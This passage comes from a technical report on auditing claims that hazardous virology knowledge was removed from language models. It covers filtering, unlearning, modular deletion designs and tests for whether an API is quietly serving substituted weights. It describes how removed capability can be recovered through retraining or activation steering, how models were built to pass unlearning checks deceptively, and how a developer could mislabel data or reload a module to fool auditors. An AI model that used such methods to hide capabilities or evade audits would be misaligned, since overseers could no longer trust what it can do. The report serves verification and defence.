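The stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last part of training to a small language model, which let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but many of the discarded documents were harmless. According to Shilov and colleagues, the second-stage classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

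O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the benchmark before they could measure the effect of filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, so a model can look fairly knowledgeable without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

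O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the benchmark. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training, which typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, even though none of the text concerned biology. An auditor could use this as an easy first check. A model can't learn virology from harmless text, so if its score jumps after such training, it already had the knowledge.

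The filtered models were still vulnerable to direct manipulation of their internal activity, which was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not on the other version. The researchers suspect that the manipulation taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, and getting good data may be harder.

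A filtered model can still use what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers combined such passages with fine-tuning. A claim that the weights contain no virology could therefore be true even if the product gives useful virology help once it can search the web. An auditor assessing the product has to test it with its search tools switched on.

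How far these results apply to frontier models is uncertain. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were not trained as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that some frontier developers mentioned filtering their data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had evaluated the result. Outsiders therefore can't assess these claims.

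### Unlearning in 2026

Newer unlearning methods score better, but evaluations published in 2026 still find that much of the removed capability can be recovered. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, gives most weight to tests by Łucki and colleagues on models that had been trained to unlearn the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. They edited one model's internal activity, without changing its weights, and raised its biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge.

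*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) covers eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated with unlearning. Modest retraining raised accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points for the RMU version and by 30 for a variant called Adaptive-RMU. Some of the other versions gained very little, but that doesn't show that the capability had been deleted. Several of them had collapsed, so they were bad at everything and couldn't relearn much. In others, the unlearning had barely changed the model, so there was presumably little lost performance to regain. An auditor who reported only the gain from retraining couldn't distinguish a broken model or an untouched one from one whose capability had been deleted, so the report also has to include the score before retraining and the model's general ability.

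*BLADE* (2026) presents a method tested on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. The method scored 0.97 out of 1 in one comparison, and the next-best method, PDU, scored 0.83. Both scores fell after further training on the forgotten data. That is weak evidence that the facts were still in the models, because a model that had never known them would also learn them from this training.

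*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also used TOFU, but made a fairer comparison by including a model retrained without the facts. Its new method, DareU, resisted relearning better than three older methods but fell short of the retrained model. Even this result may overstate how well DareU works, because Deeb and Roger removed fine-tuned facts much more easily than facts learned earlier.

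*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why recovery is so easy. It reports that most methods alter the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, along which its activity varies most, and that retraining restores these quickly. Changes to the minor directions last longer, and a method that targets them significantly reduced recovery on WMDP and on the dataset of historical years. However, outperforming other unlearning methods does not show that the resulting model matches one that never saw the material.

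### Why the final weights don't prove what was in the training data

Much research on unlearning began with privacy law, which in some places lets people demand that a company stop using their data. The claim to check in those cases is about the model's past, that these records played no part in producing the current model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove such a claim from the weights.

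Their argument rests on how training works. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of *b* examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − *η* · (average gradient over the batch),

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and *η* sets the size of the step. Only the average matters, so two different batches with the same average produce the same new weights. Suppose that for every batch containing a certain record there is another batch without it that gives practically the same average. Then the same final weights could have come from training with the record or without it. If "unlearned" means having weights that training without the record could have produced, the model already qualifies, and the company can claim success without changing anything.

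Matching batches become easier to find as batches grow. If individual updates vary around their mean with total variance *σ*², the chance that the average of a batch of *b* updates lies more than *ε* from the mean is at most *σ*²/(*bε*²). If *σ*²/*ε*² is 100, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two averages that are each within *ε* of the mean are within 2*ε* of each other. A whole training run needs a match at every step, and Thudi and colleagues prove that the probability of having all these matches approaches 1 as batches grow and everything else stays fixed.

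The proof assumes that training averages over batches, as it does for nearly all large models, and that the original and substitute examples are independent draws from the same source. It also assumes that the person checking accepts small discrepancies, which is realistic because different hardware gives slightly different results, and that the developer holds the full training record and can choose large batches. Thudi and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that every dataset is one. In a small experiment with a simple network that reads handwritten digits, they replaced batches containing a single chosen example. With batches of 1,000, the discrepancy was around one millionth.

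The assumption about a common source matters for the virology claim because removing a whole subject changes the mix of text. One person's records may closely resemble thousands of others, but batches of cookery and law may never move the weights the way virology does. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so it neither shows nor rules out that they could.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. The auditor therefore has to examine the training itself and needs proof of which data went into each computation. Ordinary training logs aren't enough, because the developer who wrote them could have substituted the data.

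### Replies and later attacks

Researchers still disagree about how practical this kind of substitution is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods leave discrepancies large enough for a checker to notice easily. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also gives reason for optimism, showing mathematically that data points which would produce nearly the same update are rare. But its analysis covers only replacement at a single step, not deception spread over many steps.

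Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a dishonest provider could pass both main types of check then available, including exact reproduction of the retraining, and still keep information from the data it claimed to have removed. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, therefore assumes that the provider controls the training, the logs and the final model.

Cryptography could take away some of that control. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system that lets the provider prove it carried out the unlearning computation correctly without revealing the data. The system includes countermeasures against two known ways of forging the record. The computation required is a serious obstacle. According to *ZK-APEX* (2025), proofs of full retraining are impractical to generate, and full retraining is the only procedure that makes it clear the data played no part.

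### Testing a claim about capability

An auditor concerned with dangerous capabilities can avoid much of this dispute, because identical weights running in identical software can do the same things, whatever data produced them. If training with and without a certain virology paper produced the same model, that model would be equally dangerous either way, and retraining it would give the same curve.

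A developer that says "We deleted the virology" is making one claim about what it did to the model and another about what the model can now do. An auditor can test the second claim without trusting the developer's training records, provided the definition of "working knowledge" of virology specifies both a benchmark score and how much retraining is allowed. One successful recovery within that limit would refute the claim. A failed attempt would support it only for the amount and kind of retraining tried.

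Testing for a hidden capability by training the model requires the right to train it, and a developer may offer only more limited access. Checking the model's outputs is then weak evidence that the capability has been deleted. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image classifiers that gave the answers expected after unlearning but kept their internal representations unchanged. These classifiers passed output-based checks about 97% of the time, whether the request was to forget a whole category of images or individual ones.

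Their alternative needs gray-box access to the model before and after unlearning. It measures how far the model's internal representations of the supposedly forgotten images have moved, and compares this with the shift for similar images the model was meant to keep, so that general drift doesn't count as forgetting. At least two of four measures must show a clear difference. The check correctly classified 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for individual images, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. It assumes that the representations come from the model under audit.

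Zhou and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, and their results don't cover a problem that could arise with language models. RMU deliberately changes a model's internal representations, so a model treated with it might well pass a check that looks for such changes. Yet Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered most of what RMU was supposed to have removed.

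## Designs that keep a dangerous capability in a removable part

Unlearning is hard to verify because a model stores knowledge of virology in weights that it also uses for other things. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by planning the deletion before training begins. The developer sets aside a small part of the weights, trains the model so that dangerous text changes only that part, and then deletes it. If this works, the remaining weights resemble those of a model trained on filtered data, and an auditor can check whether a specific set of weights is present.

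### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Ordinary training computes gradients backwards through the model, from each unit *u* to the units *v* that feed into it. Gradient routing adds a factor *α* to each step:

gradient at *v* = sum over all *u* of *α* · (gradient at *u*) · (effect of *v* on *u*).

The value of *α* depends on the text. If it is 1 on every connection, training is ordinary. Setting it to 0 on some connections stops that text from changing the weights behind them. This affects only learning, and the model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

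Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of virology to a removable part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments, including "virus", "genome" and "influenza", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. (Neurons are small units that do much of the processing in a layer.) When they deleted those neurons, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 1.687 on hazardous biology texts but by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. A short repair on web text undid most of the general damage. They then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. Its loss on biology stayed 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on web text.

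The biology figure hardly changed, at 0.171, when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen words out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words. They call this absorption. Once some neurons specialise in a topic, they also help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves the rest of the model less to learn from it. This matters because nobody can label every dangerous sentence in a training set. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make a small model forget children's stories about forests and trees. Routing removed more than data filtering did when some of these stories lacked labels, though general performance suffered. Filtering withstood retraining best when every story had a label.

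### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues published an improved version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they marked one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every layer. Let *M* stand for the marked weights and *R* for the rest. The training program treats each text according to its label.

| Label on the text | Marked weights during prediction | Weights that change |
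|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active | Only *M* |
| General | Set to zero | Only *R* |
| None | Active | Both |

For biology text, the program computes all the gradients and then discards those for *R*. In simplified form, with *L* as the loss and *η* as the step size:

new *M* = *M* − *η* · ∂*L*(*M*, *R*)/∂*M*, and *R* stays the same.

For general text, it makes the prediction without the marked weights:

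new *R* = *R* − *η* · ∂*L*(0, *R*)/∂*R*, and *M* stays the same.

This teaches the model to handle general text without *M*, so it suffers less damage when the developer permanently sets *M* to zero at the end of training. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradients at the neurons' outputs. That method also distorts the gradients for other weights and lets some of the unwanted material into *R*. Directly discarding the updates to *R* avoids both problems.

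To study missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label and could change any weight. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The researchers call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

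965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text lacked labels. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the whole model learns from any text the filter misses. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that the method improves with size, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

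After the deletion, the Wikipedia model was worse at predicting biology than filtered models with the same general performance. Reaching a given level of general performance took about 5% to 6% more computing power than ordinary training. In the retraining test, the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology, as many as the more strictly filtered model. Part of this resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match its general performance, the later part of its relearning curve converged with that of the less strictly filtered model. All these results measure text prediction. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

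### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

In July 2026, the company AE Studio and Anthropic published a design with a separate module for each dangerous subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is

*h*(out) = *E*₁(*h*(in)) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*(in)) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*(in)).

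*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. Each of the other *E*s is a module, and its *m* is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Turning these four modules on or off gives 16 possible versions of the model from one training run.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. Every virology batch updates the module, and it also updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen during this step, but in the main experiment the probability was 50%, so the core learned directly from about half of the virology batches.

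Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance on a subject with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject as well as the tested model does, then divide the amount of training up to that point by the amount in the full run. A ratio of 1 means the tested model does as well on the subject as the fully trained ordinary model. The most complete published figures come from a model with 26 million parameters that learned to write children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were stored in removable modules.

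| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw because other stories teach them most of what they need. Deletion therefore succeeds if the resulting model matches the filtered one, as it did with GRAM. The results depended heavily on the probability that the core learns from the removable topics. When that probability was zero, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.90 for general stories. When the core always learned from the removable topics, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. A developer therefore loses some general performance by choosing a cleaner deletion, and an auditor would want to know which probability it used.

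The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each removable subject. Deleting a module lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Retraining on half a million tokens per subject, repeated up to 200 times, restored about as much performance as it did in the filtered models, while the model treated with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost. Half a million tokens is small compared with the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Roland and colleagues say that it represents a limited adversary and that even filtered models would partly recover with more tokens.

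In another experiment, on models with 400 million parameters, the labels were removed from half of the training text. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, and its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Once the module was deleted, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. A developer could therefore report that deletion had a greater effect as its models grew, even though the larger models also retained more knowledge of virology.

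### Removable experts

The three designs above apply while a model is first learning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried in October to move hazardous knowledge within models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts and uses only the best few. The layer's output is

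*y* = sum over the chosen experts of *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x* is the layer's internal activity for the token, *E*ᵢ is an expert and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 such experts in each layer and picks eight per token. Despite the name, an expert doesn't normally correspond to a subject, and knowledge of virology may be spread over many of them.

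Jin and colleagues identified the experts that hazardous text used more often than ordinary text did. They copied the top eight in each layer, added the copies as new experts, and weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts, while general text was processed without them and updated only the old experts. Both kinds of text also trained the router, and extra loss terms steered hazardous text towards the new experts. The researchers then deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to the rest of the model. These are the scores on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

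| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same version after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the experts left between 65% and 84% of the score's margin above chance. Jin and colleagues explain that some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and some in parts of the model that this training never changes, such as the attention heads. RMU produced most of the remaining drop, and ordinary fine-tuning reversed much of it. The researchers had removed life-science material from the general instruction data used for fine-tuning, so the model is unlikely to have learned the biology from it. Most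 of the knowledge that came back was probably already in the remaining weights.

Jin and colleagues report that only their method kept the hazardous knowledge out after fine-tuning. That result depends on fine-tuning the complete model, so that the new experts absorb any hazardous material, and then deleting those experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the experts, so their situation is closer to the fourth row of the table. Hacking knowledge was less of a problem, since the same direct fine-tuning raised cybersecurity scores only to about 36%, compared with 51% to 59% originally.

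The deletion and RMU together reduced general ability modestly. On MMLU, a broad exam, Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% and Gemma 4's from 74.3% to 68.7%. Biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of each model's drop.

### How close this is to real products

The largest model trained from scratch with one of these designs has 5 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues modified larger public models, including a Qwen3.5 model with about 35 billion parameters. Anthropic says that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale, and that it is not sure it will ever use it in production. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether turning such a model into a chat assistant would strengthen or erode the separation. Interest is growing, however, and AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario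 Amodei, named the research as a promising way to make openly released models safer.

### What an auditor could inspect

The researchers claim that their designs remove capabilities. Roland, Jin and their colleagues also present the designs as a way to control access, so that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could have the virology module while the public does not. None of the researchers claims that the designs would expose a dishonest developer. The idea that an auditor could use them this way is an inference that nobody has tested.

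If the developer in the virology example trained its model with GRAM and says that it deleted the virology module before release, an auditor with white-box access could start with the weights file, which lists every block of numbers and its size. In the 800-million-parameter model, each layer's core had 6,400 neurons and each module 640, so a missing module would show in the file's layout. Selective gradient masking leaves the marked weights in place in the file, so the auditor would check that they are all zero. With removable experts, the auditor can learn very little from the layout, because a Qwen3.5 model has 256 experts per layer after the deletion, the same number as the original model with all its biology knowledge.

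Even a clear gap in the file doesn't show that the missing block contained virology. To check, the auditor also needs the complete version, and should delete the module personally and test the model before and after. As with unlearning, a lower virology score may only mean that the deletion damaged the model in general, so the auditor should also test it on unrelated subjects and, ideally, compare the result with deleting a different part of the same size. Jin and colleagues made this comparison on Intern-S2. Deleting randomly chosen old experts barely changed the biology score, from 79.4% to 78.9%, while deleting the new ones lowered it to 64.3%.

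The complete version also helps an auditor who suspects sandbagging. If the developer has handed over the real module, the score with the module on shows what the model can do.

A large difference between a model's scores with and without the removable part can still mislead an auditor. After unlearning with RMU, putting the new experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the experts store the knowledge. But the model without the experts reached 63.0% after fine-tuning on text with no life science in it. Apparently the rest of the model also held the knowledge, and RMU had hidden it. The auditor therefore also has to retrain the model without the removable part, starting with harmless text.

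### How the inference could fail

Some virology knowledge may end up outside the module even if the developer is honest. GRAM can deliberately let the core learn from some of the virology text to improve performance. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler method that trains the core on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small removable add-on for each subject. The simpler method would suit an auditor better in this respect, because text labeled as virology never changes the core. The two methods performed about equally well in the main experiment. But with half the labels missing, the simpler method did no better than filtering, because its core learned from all the unlabeled virology text.

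Labels are a more serious weakness if the developer is dishonest, because the developer assigns them. The favourable results on missing labels come mainly from experiments that put the text without labels in a separate group and left the modules switched on, so they could absorb it. In selective gradient masking, however, the marked weights are off while the model learns from text labelled "general", so everything it learns from that text goes into the weights that the developer will keep. A developer that labelled laboratory protocols "general" and textbooks "virology" could delete a real module in front of an auditor and keep the more dangerous part of the subject. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question. The auditor would need to see how the developer sorted the text and test the stripped model on practical problems as well as textbook facts.

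Even with honest labels, it is unclear where virology ends. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A model without its virology module could still work out a good deal from what it knows about cells and genetics. Anthropic calls this an open problem for both filtering and GRAM. A model with the module removed, like a filtered one, can also use virology that someone puts in the prompt. A reader raised this in a comment on the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' post, and the reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users supply. The auditor would have to check that safeguard separately.

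The deleted module may also still exist. A developer that filters the training data need never produce a version that knows virology. With GRAM or selective gradient masking, the complete model exists when training ends, and the design is partly meant to let the developer supply it to trusted users. Jin and colleagues' method puts the removed experts back for fine-tuning, so the developer has to keep them. If the developer then said "We deleted the virology", that would be true only of the public version, because the company would still have the module. An auditor can at least ask where the module is, who can load it and which customers have it, and the developer should be able to answer. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a module could reveal when a model is using the capability, so an auditor inside the company might be able to check the developer's answers against records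 of that activity.

Restoring the capability is also easier than with a filtered model, which would need suitable data and more training. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's contribution from zero to one, with no training, restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. At two bytes per weight, one of the modules in their 800-million-parameter model would take up about 100 megabytes, although a frontier model's would be much larger. A developer could pass every test with the virology module removed, then reload it the same day. Only a check on the running model, such as a hash comparison or attestation, could reveal the change.

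## Checking that the model in use is the model that was audited

An audit result applies to one set of weights running in one configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before every conversation), the filters, the tools the model can use, and the routing software that sends each request to a particular model. A developer can change any of these on its own servers without telling anyone, while customers keep using a product with the same name. If an auditor tested a model with web search off and found no working knowledge of virology, turning search on could make that finding irrelevant even though the weights are unchanged.

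*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three such changes in 2025, when users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a condition fails, so someone would have to notice the failure.

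An auditor can check whether the model has changed in three ways. Comparing the service's answers with those of the audited model requires little or no help from the developer. Comparing hashes of the weights requires access to the developer's files and trust that the service really uses them. Attestation, a signed record that the hardware produces of what it is running, requires the developer to have special equipment and the auditor to trust its manufacturer.

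### Comparing two sets of answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one question don't show that two different models wrote them. The auditor has to compare the whole range of answers that each model tends to give. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, express the honest case as a null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject:

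*P*actual(*y* | *x*) = *P*spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* the auditor might send.

The left side is the probability that the service answers *y*, and the right side is the probability that the specified model would. If the two differ for some prompts, the service is not running the specified model as described.

A two-sample test collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Then

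MMD² = (average *k* within the trusted sample) + (average *k* within the service's sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the samples).

If one model wrote both samples, answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. Suppose that pairs within each sample agree at 12 positions on average and pairs across the samples agree at 10. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give 4 or more, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that one model wrote both samples, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

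Cai and colleagues tried this on quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. With smaller models, the test detected the rounded version less than 20% of the time, even when that version answered every request. It did better with larger models, but when the rounded version supplied only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but they were only about 50% accurate, the same as guessing, at telling rounded and original versions of the same model apart.

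A rounded copy can do nearly everything the original can, so failing to detect one would matter little for a claim about virology. The result is still concerning, because a copy lightly fine-tuned on virology might also answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the audited model does. Most of this research concerns resellers who save money by serving a cheaper model. A developer hiding a capability would have a different motive and would probably use a substitute much closer to the audited model.

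### False alarms from honest services

The null hypothesis is so strict that even honest services often violate it. Computer chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the type of chip, the software, and which other customers' requests the chip is processing at the same time. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, and every later word depends on that one. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services with random word choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

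Providers also choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and penalties for repeating words. Few document these choices. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that all offered the same open model. Their test distinguished the providers in 14 of 15 pairs, and the researchers attributed this to rounding and differences in low-level software. An auditor who treated every such difference as evidence of substitution would therefore wrongly accuse nearly all of these providers of serving a different model.

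*API-TAIL* (2026), an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests a broader null hypothesis, that some legitimate configuration of the model could have produced the answers. It also looks for partial substitution, in which only a fraction of the answers come from another model. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, and uses them to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

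*z*(*T*) = sum of (*s* − *H*) over the tokens ÷ √(sum of *σ*² over the tokens).

For each token, *s* is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the expected value of the surprise, and *σ*² is its variance, all calculated at temperature *T*. The auditor picks the *T* that brings the sum of the *z* scores closest to zero. This cancels most of the effect of legitimate settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, while answers from another model still stand out individually. The auditor then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the main tests, it was between five and eight answers out of 200.

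The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. One audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip. The table shows the share of such audits that detected a substitute, for answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
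| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative of different design | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the short-answer experiments, two older tests, including MMD, detected none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers had adjusted the tests to tolerate the same honest variation. But with the longer answers in the table, *API-TAIL* nearly always missed the previous version of the same model when that version ran on its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. With answers of at most 30 tokens, it detected that substitute at a 10% share in 42% of audits with 200 requests and 71% with 400. The failure on longer answers is the most worrying result for an auditor, because a developer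 that restored a capability would also be serving a close relative of the audited model from its own platform.

Tolerating legitimate differences in configuration creates another problem in a safety audit. A test can safely ignore the default system prompt when checking whether customers got the model they paid for. But the system prompt may also contain the safeguards, and such a test could miss their removal, so the auditor would have to repeat some of the original safeguard tests as well.

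### When the auditor has no weights

Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, but IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, needs only the text a model returns. The auditor asks the model for random digits or strings, because models are poor at randomness and each has its own biases. The auditor also trains a classifier to recognize these biases, using output from a trusted service and from likely substitutes. With 80 requests, when a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, IRIS detected it in 85% of audits on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and estimated the replaced share to within about four percentage points. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. In the other 54 pairs, the two models were too alike for a reliable test, and some were related models that may have shared training.

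*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) also compares a suspect service with a trusted one. It runs a separate test on each of several prompts and combines the results into one verdict. Neither method provides a way to get a trusted service when the developer is the only company that runs the model. An auditor could perhaps collect reference answers from weights it has identified during the audit and keep them for later comparisons. The settings would have to match those of the service being checked, or the auditor would have to collect answers under several settings.

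Some services add a further difficulty by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only a summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, turn the summary into a place for a secret mark. Before release, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a summary and calculates

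*Z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *C* is the count, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. An unusually low score suggests that a different model wrote the summary.

The researchers tested this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using a test set in which half the summaries came from a substitute model. With one summary per verdict and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in programming. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection in mathematics to 79% on average. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the mark passed 63% of the time.

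The method works only if the developer cooperates by running the add-on. It also checks the summary, not the answer. If separate processes write the two, the audited model could be summarising an answer from a model that no auditor has seen.

### Watching for change over time

An auditor can test whether a model has changed between visits without identifying which model it is. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the null hypothesis *θ*₀ = *θ*₁, where *θ*₀ and *θ*₁ are the model's weights at the first visit and a later one. The auditor compares the service's new answers with its earlier ones, and so needs neither the weights nor a trusted copy of the model.

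Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to do such monitoring. They estimate that hourly checks on one service would cost 14 US cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. They send the service the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, together with the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over many requests, do the same for a later period, and take the mean difference between the two sets of averages. In laboratory tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights, because LoRA changed the models far less.

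Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. All but three affected models with openly available weights, and none were in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The researchers' method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software, so without information from inside the companies, they couldn't confirm that any of the 37 changes involved new weights.

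Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's service did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method designed for ordinary users of a service, which analyzes the first token of the reply.

An auditor could begin monitoring the service on the day the audit ends and repeat the virology tests whenever it detects a change. This would miss a swap made before the monitoring began, because the service would appear stable while running weights that were never audited.

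### Three hundred queries

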